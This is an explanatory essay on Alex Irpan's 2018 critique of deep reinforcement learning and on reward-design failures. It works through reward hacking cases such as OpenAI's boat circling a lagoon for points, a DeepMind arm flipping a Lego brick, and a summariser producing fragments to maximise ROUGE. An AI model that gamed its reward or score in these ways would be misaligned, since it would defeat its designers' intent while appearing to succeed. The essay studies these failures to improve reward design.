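# Reward hacking and reward-design failures in Alex Irpan's essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet"

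## What did Irpan's essay argue about reward functions?

In February 2018 Alex Irpan, a robotics researcher at Google, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, a long essay on his personal blog about how deep reinforcement learning fails. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error: an agent, such as the program that controls a robot, learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. "Deep" RL uses a neural network as the agent. By 2018 programs trained this way had played Go and many Atari video games at or above human level, and Irpan thought the excitement had misled newcomers about how easily the method works. Part of the essay is about rewards that went wrong. A boat in a racing game circled for points, and a robot arm tipped over a Lego block that it should have lifted. AI safety writers have since retold some of these cases many times.

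According to DeepAI's profile *Alex Irpan*, Irpan finished a mathematics and computer science degree at Berkeley in 2016 and a one-year research residency at Google in 2017, then joined the company's Brain Robotics team. He wrote the essay for people about to try deep RL for the first time. He had watched several such people take up a "toy problem" that proved much harder than it looked, and he wanted more people in the field, provided they knew what they were getting into. The essay reached far beyond that group. In *Three Years Later* (2018), a post of blog statistics, Irpan reported that the essay had 145,502 views by August 2018, while his next most-read post of the year had 3,311.

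The essay begins with its complaints about deep RL and ends more optimistically. Deep RL needs enormous amounts of data. One of the best Atari systems of the time took about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play, to reach a human standard that most people reach in minutes. Other methods often do better, especially those that can plan with a simulator. Deep RL also needs someone to supply a reward function, and good ones are hard to design. Even with a good reward, the agent can get stuck in a local optimum, a behaviour that beats every small variation on it but is worse than some quite different behaviour. What it learns may work only in the environment it trained in. Results are also unstable. When Irpan trained an agent ten times to balance a simulated pendulum, changing only the random seed, three of the runs failed.

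Reward design, in the middle of this list, is a different kind of problem from the rest. Faster computers make it easier to meet the need for data, and better exploration (trying actions whose results are unknown) helps an agent escape a local optimum. If the reward function rewards the wrong behavior, neither helps, and an agent with unlimited data and perfect search would do the wrong thing very well.

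Irpan limited his criticism to how deep RL behaves in practice, and was not confident that it applied to smaller problems or simpler forms of RL. He also chose papers for their bad results and left out their good ones, so the essay provides evidence that these failures happen and of what they look like, but little evidence of how often they happen.

### Agents, policies and rewards

An RL problem has an agent and an environment. At each time step the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its policy, and the reward function is the formula or program that computes the number. Training changes the policy little by little so that the total reward over an attempt, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, becomes as large as possible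 on average. (Many algorithms count later rewards for somewhat less than early ones.)

Two of Irpan's own examples make this concrete. Both run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator that many RL researchers use. In Reacher, the agent controls a flat arm with two segments, fixed at one end, and has to bring the free end to a target. Its action is a pair of torques, one for each joint. The documentation in Farama Foundation's *Reacher*, from the organisation that maintains the task, gives the reward at each step as

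reward = −(distance from fingertip to target) − 0.1 × (sum of the squared torques)

If the fingertip is 0.2 metres from the target and the agent applies a torque of 0.5 at each joint, the reward is −0.2 − 0.05 = −0.25. The second term, which Irpan calls a small control cost, penalizes violent movement. The best possible reward is zero, when the fingertip rests on the target and the agent applies no torque.

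HalfCheetah is a two-legged robot that can move only forward or backward in a vertical plane. Irpan describes its reward simply as its velocity. Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah* gives it as forward velocity minus a small penalty for large torques. Over the standard 1,000 steps of 0.05 seconds each, the velocities add up to twenty times the distance covered. The agent therefore gets the most reward by going as far forward as it can in 50 simulated seconds without using too much torque. Irpan wanted a running gait, but the formula has no term for gait or for which way up the robot is, and some trained agents have moved very oddly as a result.

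### Why the reward has to be right

Irpan's central claim is that the reward function "must capture exactly what you want", and he stresses "exactly". His reason is that RL tends to overfit to the reward. Training searches for whatever behaviour scores well under the formula as written, which can include behaviour the formula's author never thought of.

He explains this with a comparison to black-box optimisation. A black-box optimiser looks for the input that gives the highest output of some function, but it can only try inputs and see the outputs, not how the function works. Irpan considers model-free RL, the broadest class of RL methods, very close to this. A model-free agent has no prior description of how its environment works. Its designers assume only that the problem is a Markov decision process, meaning that what happens next depends on the current state and action and on nothing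 earlier. The agent has to learn from experience which actions bring +1. It gets the same number whether it earns a point by doing the task or through an oversight in the reward formula, so either point strengthens the behaviour that came before it, regardless of what the designer intended.

The comparison explains the indifference well, though it may overstate the role of the missing model. The problem comes mainly from maximising the reward as written, so it affects any method that does this, with or without a model. A planner with a perfect simulator of HalfCheetah would also pick whichever movement gave the highest total reward, and it might find a loophole sooner. It could use the simulator to predict the results of its actions, but not to learn which results a person would accept.

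A reward function can work without describing "exactly" what its designer wants. Nobody wants an arm to minimise distance plus a tenth of squared torque, but the Reacher reward works because its designers are happy with the behaviour that scores best under it. Many different formulas can have the same best policy. The demand for exactness makes more sense when applied to behaviour. Of the things an agent might learn to do, those that earn the most reward should be ones the designer would accept. This is weaker than requiring a perfect description of the goal, but it is still hard to check because it covers behaviours that nobody has imagined yet.

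### Correct rewards and learnable rewards

Irpan argues that it is easy to write a reward function, but hard to write one that encourages the right behaviour and that an agent can also learn from. He contrasts sparse and shaped rewards to show how these two requirements conflict.

An agent receives a sparse reward only when it completes the task, while a shaped reward also credits partial progress. The Farama Foundation offers one of its robot-arm tasks in both forms. In the sparse version, the agent gets −1 at every step until the gripper is within five centimetres of its target, and 0 when it is there. In the dense version, the reward at every step is the negative of the gripper's distance from the target, so any movement closer increases it.

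A sparse reward is easy to get right, since the designer only has to recognise success, but learning from it can be hopeless. *Continual Learning* (2020) gives the example of a robot that earns one point for putting a basketball in the basket, which it has to do once by chance before it has anything to learn from. If a task needs one particular sequence of twenty actions, with four choices at each step, a random attempt succeeds about once in a trillion tries (4²⁰ is roughly 1.1 × 10¹²). All the failed attempts earn the same total, so the agent has no grounds for preferring one to another.

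A shaped reward gives the agent feedback long before it can do the whole task. But the designer has to define what counts as progress, and each definition is another chance to reward the wrong thing. Irpan warns that shaping can bias learning towards behaviour that earns the rewards for progress without completing the task. He sees two ways to repair a faulty shaped reward. One is to go back to a sparse reward, which sometimes works but often leaves the agent with too little to learn from. The other is to keep adding terms and adjusting their coefficients until the agent behaves as intended. Irpan had done this when he had to, and he called it an unfulfilling fight from which he never felt he had learnt anything.

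Irpan writes that any use of shaping brings a chance of learning a policy that optimises the wrong objective. Taken literally, this warning is too broad. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) draws on 1999 work by Andrew Ng and colleagues showing that a designer can add rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The method gives every state a value, called its potential, then adds reward when the agent's potential rises and subtracts reward when it falls. In the simplest case, where later rewards count in full, an agent that leaves a state and returns to it gains nothing from the extra rewards. Irpan does not mention this result, but it would not have removed his difficulty, because the guarantee is useful only if the original reward is already correct, and it applies to the best policy, which the agent may never find. It also doesn't cover rewards that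 people put together by hand in the way he describes.

That way of working was common, and it continued after the essay. *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes task designers who use trial and error to find a reward that both matches the true measure of success and allows fast learning. The paper instead keeps the reward sparse and tries to make it learnable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still treated reward design as an important challenge alongside the power of the learning algorithm.

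Irpan returned to the same two difficulties when he moved to Google DeepMind's AI safety team. The first core view on safety he lists in *switching to ai safety* (Irpan, 2024) is that a system easily ends up optimising something other than its designer's objective, because a substitute may be easier to optimise or the real objective may be hard to describe. The first cause corresponds to the temptation to use a learnable reward in the 2018 essay, and the second to the difficulty of writing a correct one.

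### Benchmarks with the reward built in

Irpan's account of the popular benchmarks suggests why many RL researchers of the time were not preoccupied with reward design, despite its difficulty. Atari games come with a score, and researchers took maximising it to be the goal, so nobody had to define a reward and everyone could compare results on the same one. Treating the score as the goal was as much a convention as a fact about the games, since a player may want something other than points. But once the field had accepted this convention, the reward matched the goal by definition.

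The MuJoCo tasks also made rewards easier to write, because the simulator holds the exact position and velocity of every object. A reward like Reacher's takes one line of code. A physical arm needs sensors good enough to measure the distance to its target, and for many jobs people might want a robot to do, it is unclear what to measure at all. Irpan offers these points as reasons why researchers liked the benchmarks. Someone could therefore publish on RL for years without designing a reward from scratch, and meet the difficulty only when they turned to a problem of their own. Irpan was writing for readers in that position.

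Some real problems have a "learnable, ungameable reward", which Irpan lists among the properties that deep RL's successes tend to share. Two-player games have one, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. So does neural architecture search, in which an RL agent designs neural networks and is rewarded for each design's accuracy on held-out data. This accuracy is what the researchers care about, and even a rise from 70% to 71% increases the reward. Irpan thinks this helps explain why the agent needed only about 12,800 trial networks, when other tasks took millions of examples. Where a reward has to be shaped, he advises making it frequent, with a short delay between an action and its consequence. His only advice for finding out whether an agent can learn from a given reward is to try it.

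### A critic inside the field

Irpan criticizes his own field in the essay, but he says early on that he would not work on RL if he did not believe in it, and that researchers make faster progress on problems once they agree on what the problems are. The last part of the essay lists possible improvements, several of which involve rewards. Researchers could add learning signals to a sparse reward, use RL only to fine-tune an agent that has first learned in some other way, or have a system learn rewards from human demonstrations or ratings instead of writing them by hand. He singles out a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a reward learned from human ratings was easier to learn from than the original hand-written one. He closes by saying that he will keep telling people that RL cannot solve their problem, and will also tell them to ask again in a few years.

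Two years later, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan raised. For cases where no reward function exists, Tessler pointed to methods that learn from people's preferences. These methods answer Irpan's complaint that somebody has to write the reward function. The other half of his argument still holds, because an agent will fit the mistakes in a learned reward as readily as those in a written one.

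Looking back in January 2024, Irpan (2024) wrote that deep RL from scratch had indeed been horribly inefficient, and that he had always expected people to end up applying RL on top of models trained by other means. They had done so with language models, but he was not entirely pleased. Colleagues who trained these models on human feedback told him that almost any RL algorithm would work as long as the preference data was good.

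## How did the boat and the Lego arm earn reward without doing the task?

The boat comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild*, an OpenAI blog post that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei published in December 2016. OpenAI had recently begun to train agents through Universe, its software for letting an agent use a computer as a person does, which according to OpenAI meant looking at the pixels on the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. One training game was CoastRunners, a boat race.

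Most people who play CoastRunners think the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for getting round the course. OpenAI included the game in an internal benchmark for RL systems on racing games and used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect how well a boat raced.

The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its circle to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20 percent more than human players on average, and more than was possible by completing the course normally. Clark and Amodei didn't give raw scores, the number of runs or the name of the learning algorithm. In *Retro Contest*, which introduced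 a successor to Universe, OpenAI also wrote that the Universe environments were often unreliable because they detected the state of a game from the screen. The 20 percent is best treated as a rough figure, but the argument holds as long as circling scored more than racing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the course has 40 targets worth 10 points each. A good racer hits all of them and finishes in 100 seconds, for 400 points. A boat circling in the lagoon hits three targets every 6 seconds, for 30 points per circuit. In 100 seconds it can complete 16 circuits and score 480.

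The natural fix is a bonus for finishing. With a limit of 100 seconds, any bonus above 80 points would make racing the better choice. With a limit of 200 seconds, no bonus, however large, would make the boat race straight away, because it could circle for the first half, race in the second, and earn 480 points more than by racing immediately. Irpan imagines a sparse reward instead, +1 for finishing under a given time and 0 otherwise. This removes the incentive to circle, because hitting the targets earns nothing.

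The boat could keep earning points by circling because the targets reappeared. If each target gave points only once, the lagoon would be worth 30 points. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) call reappearing items a trap in a reward meant to draw a player along a path. They doubt that the agent would have learned to circle if the track had no lagoon, and conclude that a designer has to judge a reward function together with its environment.

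Clark and Amodei suggested ways to rely less on a hand-written reward formula. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of this feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could infer from many similar games that the goal of a race is to finish, although it might carry over a wrong lesson, such as that leaving the road hardly matters. They did not report trying any of these methods on the boat.

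### Why a closed loop need not pay

RL researchers had met the same problem in the 1990s. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) recounts the case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* and simplifies it to a line of states, where the agent loses 1 point for every step and gains an extra 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward then earns a net 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains a point each time it goes forward and back.

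Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the formula for potential-based shaping, the way of rewarding progress that leaves the best policies unchanged. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, the designer adds, for a move from s to s′,

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much a reward one step later counts. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward carries the same guarantee without further assumptions about the environment, and they traced some well-known shaping failures to bonuses that lacked this form.

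Take a loop through three states, A to B to C and back to A, with γ = 1. The added rewards are

(Φ(B) − Φ(A)) + (Φ(C) − Φ(B)) + (Φ(A) − Φ(C)) = 0

Each potential is added once and subtracted once around the loop, so the loop earns no net bonus, whatever the potentials are. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 at each state, so a step back loses 4 points instead of 1. Going forward and back still loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

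With discounting, the bonuses around a loop don't cancel exactly. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show that a loop of L steps from a state s₀ adds (γ^L − 1)Φ(s₀), which is about 0.06 for γ = 0.99, six steps and a potential of −1. The agent gains nothing overall from this if every state in which an episode can end has a potential of zero, a condition noted in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026). The discounted bonuses then add up to −Φ(s₀) by every route, so whatever the agent gains early from a loop is subtracted from what it receives later.

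For the boat, the potential could be 10 times the number of targets currently down. The boat would gain 10 points for hitting a target and lose them when the target reappeared, so a circuit of the lagoon that hit three targets would earn 30 − 30 = 0. This works only if the original reward is for finishing the race and the targets add reward only through the potential. If the game's score is still the original reward, the best policy is still to circle. The designer first has to notice that scoring points and finishing the race are different goals, which OpenAI had not done.

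Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared the two kinds of bonus directly. Their agent had to cross a small grid to a goal while seeing only the squares near it. When it got a bonus for each move that brought it closer, with no penalty for moving away, none of 20 runs learned the task, and the trained agents looped in almost every episode. They collected bonuses of 11.0 to 11.5 per episode, while reaching the goal earned less than 1. When the researchers used the same distance measure in a potential-based bonus, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

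On a map with lava, the potential-based bonus raised the share of early training episodes that ended in the lava from 23 to 53 percent. Lava ends the episode, so its potential is zero, and an agent with a negative potential gets a positive reward for stepping in. Halfway along the path, that step earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Entering the lava was never the best policy, because the agent lost the reward for reaching the goal, but an untrained agent had not yet learned this.

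### Irpan on game scores and on OpenAI's post

The CoastRunners experiment fits badly with Irpan's remark that Atari scores spare researchers the work of defining a reward, because OpenAI relied on the game's score in the same way. If the goal is a high score, the circling boat is an excellent player. It failed only at the race, which OpenAI cared about but had left out of the reward.

Agents have also earned reward without doing the task in other games. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2021 competition in NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by bringing an amulet back to the surface. Winning is very rare, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

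Irpan was at first "a bit annoyed" by OpenAI's post. He agreed with it, but thought it was obvious that RL does strange things when the reward is wrong, and felt that the post made too much of one example. He came to appreciate it as an illustration while writing his own essay, when he looked for the most compelling video of a misspecified reward and found that it was the one of the boat. By then, several speakers had also used the video to make people aware of the problem. He "begrudgingly" conceded that it was a good post.

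### The arm that flipped the brick

OpenAI took the boat's reward from the game, whereas the Lego researchers wrote theirs themselves, term by term. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The agent sets the speed of each of nine joints, six in the arm itself and three in the fingers. An episode lasts 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps of 50 milliseconds.

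With a sparse reward, 1 for stacked bricks and 0 for anything else, an agent that moves at random would hardly ever earn anything, so the researchers also rewarded the stages on the way:

| Stage | Reward at each step |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| First brick stacked on the second | 1.00 |

At every step, the agent receives the amount for the most advanced stage it is in. If it lifts the brick after 50 steps, holding it for the remaining 100 steps earns 100 × 0.25 = 25. If it has stacked the bricks by step 50, the remaining steps earn 100. The fullest version of the reward also rises smoothly as the fingers approach the first brick, and again as the held brick approaches its place on the second.

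While designing these terms, Popov and colleagues found that the agent sometimes flipped the brick over. They traced this to a grasping reward that they had calculated from the wrong reference point on the brick. Irpan specifies that the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face, which rises when the brick is lifted but also when it is tipped over. Take a brick 6 cm long and 2 cm tall (again invented numbers). When it lies flat, its bottom face is at height zero. When it is upside down, that face is 2 cm up, and when it stands on end, the centre of the face is 3 cm up. An arm could therefore earn credit for lifting by pushing the brick over, without grasping it.

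The published reward uses a height threshold of 3 cm because, according to Popov and colleagues, the brick can be that high only if the arm is holding it. As the example shows, a height threshold guarantees this only if tipping the brick can't raise the measured point that high.

Two other designs failed differently. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping led the agent to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impractical. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. With the amounts in the table, stacking still earns more reward over a whole episode. But an agent that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss of the grasping reward, so it stays in the local optimum of holding the brick. Popov and colleagues cover all three failures in one sentence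 and a video, and do not say how many runs were affected. They also omit the reward amounts used in the faulty versions, which matter for whether the flip meets Irpan's definition of reward hacking.

Popov and colleagues' reward is not potential-based, because the agent earns it for staying in a state as well as for reaching it. A potential-based reward with the same wrong reference point would have rewarded a flip only once and cancelled that reward by the end of the episode. Stacking would still have been the best policy, although the mistake could have misled the agent during training. Rewards that language models write can have a similar weakness. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. Giving the bonus only once for each milestone stops it from accumulating, but can still change which behaviour earns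 the most reward.

### Sparse rewards, shaping and starting states

Irpan says a faulty shaped reward can be replaced with a sparse one or laboriously adjusted, and both repairs apply to the brick flip. He reproduces one of the reward formulas from Popov and colleagues' paper and guesses from its many terms and coefficients that it took "a lot" of time to design. Popov and colleagues tested both approaches on the full task, with ten agents per condition. They also tried starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper.

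| What the reward pays for | Both bricks on the table at the start | Some episodes start with the brick in the gripper |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | No learning | No learning |
| Grasping and stacking | Slowly learned to grasp | Some agents learned to stack |
| Reaching, grasping and stacking | Learned to grasp sooner, but got no further | Better results |
| All three, with the smoothly rising terms | Learned to stack | Learned to stack faster and more reliably |

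A sparse reward would have removed the incentive to flip the brick, but the agent learned nothing from it, even when some episodes started with the task half-finished. When every episode started with both bricks on the table, the agent learned the task only with the most elaborate reward. It needed fewer than 10 million steps, equivalent to less than 10 hours on 16 robots.

The sparse reward worked once the researchers chose the starting states more finely. They let an already trained controller carry out the task for a random number of steps, then handed over to the learning agent. Some episodes therefore started just short of a finished stack, where even clumsy exploration could earn the reward. With these starts and no shaping, all the agents learned to stack within 1 million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots. In a final robustness test, a trained policy stacked the bricks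 in 95.5 percent of 1,000 trials from random starting positions.

This approach lets the designer keep the sparse reward, but it requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do at least part of the task. If the controller learned from a shaped reward, someone still had to design that reward. The method also requires starting episodes partway through the task, which is easy in a simulator and slower with real bricks.

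In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 RL experts and found that 92 percent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They then asked 30 experts to train an agent in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent had to spend as much time as possible not hungry, and could eat only when it was not thirsty. Fifty-three percent of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy differed significantly from what they intended. Sixty-eight percent also fitted their reward too closely to the algorithm or settings they had tried it with, so a reward that seemed to work might fail if either changed.

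One cause that Booth and colleagues found is that the experts judged how good each action was in each situation, whereas the algorithm adds up the rewards over time. Hitting a target is a good action for a boat, and holding a brick is a good action for an arm, but judging them this way leaves out what happens when the agent repeats them. The same mistake turns up in research on self-driving cars. Knox, in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each of four stretches of road and loses 1 when it crashes, for a total of 3, while a parked car gets 0. Of the nine published reward functions that Knox and colleagues could check in this way, seven gave more reward to a drive that ended in a crash halfway than to not driving at all.

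## Which failures did Irpan count as reward hacking, and what did he conclude?

The boat and the Lego arm are part of a longer list of examples in Irpan's essay, which he never sorted into reward hacks and other failures. He did define reward hacking, but his definition fits fewer of the examples than one might expect.

The oldest example, from Thompson (1997), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a genetic algorithm rather than RL to design an electronic circuit. A genetic algorithm keeps the best of many candidate designs, varies them and tests them again. Thompson ran each candidate on a real chip and scored it by measurement. The final circuit could tell two tones apart. Some of its cells had no path to the output, yet holding them at a constant value affected how well the circuit worked. They presumably influenced the other cells through some physical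 property of the chip that a circuit diagram does not show.

Irpan used the circuit to show that an optimiser accepts any gain, "even if the +1 reward isn't coming for the right reasons". But unlike the boat, the circuit did its intended task, though in a strange way, and Thompson called it highly efficient.

### The summariser and its score

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained neural networks at the software company Salesforce to summarise news articles. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures of overlap with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appear in both texts in the same order.

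Ordinary supervised training teaches a network to predict the next word of the reference summary, which doesn't directly maximise ROUGE. RL can do that. At each training step the network writes two summaries, one by drawing words at random according to its own probabilities and one by always taking the most probable word. If the random summary gets the higher score, training makes it more likely in future, and if it gets the lower score, less likely. Readability plays no part in the comparison. Paulus and colleagues also trained a network on a weighted mix of the two objectives. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, the results were:

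| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 |
| RL only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 |

Irpan quotes a summary of a motor-racing report that begins in full sentences and then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." He writes that the RL model had the highest ROUGE score and that Salesforce ended up using a different model. The RL model did score highest on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but the mixed model was slightly ahead on ROUGE-2. These measures can disagree because ROUGE-1 counts matching words, while ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of neighbouring words. For example, if the reference is "the dog chased the cat", the string "cat the chased dog the" gets full marks on ROUGE-1 but zero on ROUGE-2.

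Paulus and colleagues anticipated the bad summaries. They warned that a model can game measures like ROUGE without writing more readable summaries, and they added the supervised objective to keep the text natural. But the score they reported in the abstract, 41.16, came from the RL-only model.

### Three stories from colleagues

Irpan also heard from other RL researchers about a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. An episode ended without penalty if the agent walked out of bounds. The agent often received negative reward and rarely received positive reward, so it learned to leave immediately and finish with zero.

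A friend of Irpan's was training a simulated arm to reach a point above a table. The friend had defined the point relative to the table, which wasn't fixed in place. The arm learned to hit the table hard enough to knock it over, and the target fell with it, landing next to the end of the arm.

The last story came from a researcher's talk about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to pick up a hammer and drive in a nail. The reward depended on how far the nail went into the hole, and the robot punched the nail in without using the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer. After retraining, the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail.

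Irpan admitted that all three accounts were second-hand and that he had seen no video of any of them. He believed them because he had had too many bad experiences with RL to find them implausible. They are weak evidence, since he names no researchers and gives no reward formulas. In June 2018 he added a note to the essay asking anyone who cited one of its examples to cite the original paper, but he names no paper for these three.

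### The cheetah on its back and the spinning arm

In the next part of the essay, the reward function is no longer the main suspect. Irpan shows a HalfCheetah, the two-legged simulated robot that earns reward for forward speed, moving along on its back. He offers his "best guess" at how training led there:

1. While moving at random, the agent found that falling forward earned more than standing still.
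2. It fell forward often enough for this to become a fixed habit.
3. It then found that a single burst of force turned the fall into a backflip, which earned slightly more.
4. It repeated the backflip until that was a habit too.
5. Once it was landing on its back every time, learning to push itself forward from there was probably easier than learning to get up and run.

Each change improved on the one before, but together they led away from running. A person watching the video can see that the robot should get up, but the agent receives only numbers describing its position and movement, and a reward that is already positive.

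The other failed run is in Reacher, where an arm has to bring its tip to a target. The network's random starting weights produced extreme outputs, so the arm applied close to full force at every joint and spun. The agent needed several braking actions in a row to stop spinning, and it never tried them in this run. The reward did not favour spinning, because Reacher penalises torque. An arm spinning at full force is penalised at every step, while an arm resting on the target receives no penalty.

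Irpan blamed both failures on exploration. The agent learns from data that its current policy produces. If it explores too much, the data are mostly junk, and if it explores too little, it settles into whatever behavior it found first. Researchers had proposed remedies, such as rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar states. Irpan knew of none that worked consistently, and he doubted that anyone would find one soon.

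### Would the intended behaviour have earned more?

Irpan takes "reward hacking" to imply a clever, unexpected solution that earns more reward than the one the designer had in mind. He considers this "the exception" and says that agents much more often explore badly and end in a poor local optimum.

One way to apply this definition to each example is to ask whether the intended behaviour would have earned more reward. If so, the agent failed to find that behaviour, and better exploration might find it. If not, more training will only reinforce the wrong behaviour.

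| Failure | Would the intended behaviour have earned more? |
|---|---|
| Boat circling for points | No |
| Summariser writing fragments | No, on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L |
| HalfCheetah on its back | Yes, if it can run faster on its feet |
| Reacher arm spinning | Yes |
| Agent leaving the room | Probably |
| Arm knocking over the table | Probably about the same |
| Hand punching the nail | Probably about the same |
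| Lego arm flipping the brick | Unclear |

The boat is the clearest hack, because circling scored more than anyone could get by completing the course normally. The summariser is less clear, because a perfect copy of the reference summary would get the highest possible ROUGE score. But the network has to write its summary without seeing the reference, so the fair comparison is with readable summaries that a similar network could produce. The mixed model produced readable summaries, and they scored lower than the summariser's on two of the three measures.

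Irpan doesn't give the numbers needed to tell whether the agent that left the room was stuck in a local optimum or had found the best policy under its reward. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points and each collision costs 1. A beginner that has 20 collisions per episode and reaches the goal once in 50 episodes averages −19.8, so it does much better by leaving at once, for 0. A skilled agent that reaches the goal with two collisions earns 8, so leaving is only a local optimum. If even the best route involved more than ten collisions, leaving would be the best policy and the reward itself would be at fault. Irpan's remark that positive reward was "too hard to achieve" fits a local optimum better. The designer still made a mistake, because a large enough penalty for leaving would have made it worse than staying.

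The nail and the table are harder to classify. If the reward depends only on the nail's depth, punching the nail in earns as much as hammering it, or perhaps slightly more if punching is faster. Irpan's definition, taken strictly, excludes ties, even though these are some of the most inventive solutions in the essay. Rogero (2026) defines reward hacking more broadly in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. That definition covers any unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly without being the intended behaviour, so it includes both stories.

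The Lego flip could be either reward hacking or a local optimum. In the reward table that Popov and colleagues published, stacking earns four times as much per step as grasping, so an arm that flipped the brick for the grasping reward would be missing a much larger one. By that measure, the flip is a local optimum. But they found it while they were still designing the reward, and they don't say which version they were using. They also warn that a shaping reward typically changes which solution is best, so stacking may not have earned the most in every version. A proper lift would have earned more than a flip if the reward kept rising with the height of the brick's bottom face, but the same if the reward was a fixed amount for passing some low threshold.

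Irpan based his claim that hacking is the exception on experience and didn't count cases. Some results he cites for another purpose support the other half of his claim, that agents often get stuck under an acceptable reward. In an experiment by Houthooft and colleagues on HalfCheetah with a sparser reward, about a quarter of the runs earned almost nothing. The runs differed only in their random seed, so the reward function alone can't explain why only some failed. Comparing seeds could also help designers diagnose odd behaviour, though Irpan doesn't propose this. If another seed produces the intended behaviour with a higher score, the agent behaving oddly was stuck. If the odd behaviour has the highest score, the designer should look at the reward.

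Reward hacking may have been the exception partly because the agents of 2018 were weak. An agent has to be fairly capable before it can exploit a loophole in its reward, and many got stuck long before that. The evidence therefore doesn't show that rewards with loopholes were rare, and many of the experts in Booth and colleagues' grid-world experiment wrote faulty ones.

### Irpan's advice

Irpan came to imagine deep RL as a demon that deliberately misreads the reward and searches for the laziest possible local optimum. He thought the image "a bit ridiculous" but productive. An RL agent has no such intentions, but the image helps because it makes a designer look for easy ways to score before the agent finds them in training, and it covers both kinds of failure.

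His preferred remedy is a reward like the one for winning a two-player game, which an agent can learn from and can't game. For more on what makes a good reward, he points readers to "proper scoring rules". These are ways of paying a forecaster so that an honest forecast earns the most on average. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70 percent. One payment scheme is to pay the stated probability p if it rains and 1 − p if it doesn't. An honest forecast then earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while claiming to be certain of rain earns 0.70, so exaggeration pays. A proper rule pays 1 minus the squared error:

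- forecast of 0.7: 1 − (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.79
- forecast of 1.0: 1 − (0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1²) = 0.70

Now honesty earns more, and the same holds for any other belief the forecaster might have.

An agent can be unreliable even if its reward can't be gamed. In *tragedies of reality*, a post about robotics and language models, Irpan (2024) describes an attack that Wang, Gleave and colleagues found against superhuman Go programs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying game records and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked program. The program's objective, winning the game, was well specified, but training had still left a weakness that a person could exploit. Irpan thought it unfair to draw a very pessimistic lesson from this, because robustness had not been a main goal for the program's developers.

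Irpan would learn a reward from people where no clean one exists. For the longer term, he liked *Inverse Reward Design*, a 2017 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which the agent treats the written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted rather than as the goal itself. He was also willing to accept some local optima, arguing that humans aren't globally optimal at anything either and that an agent stuck in one is still useful if it does better than people.

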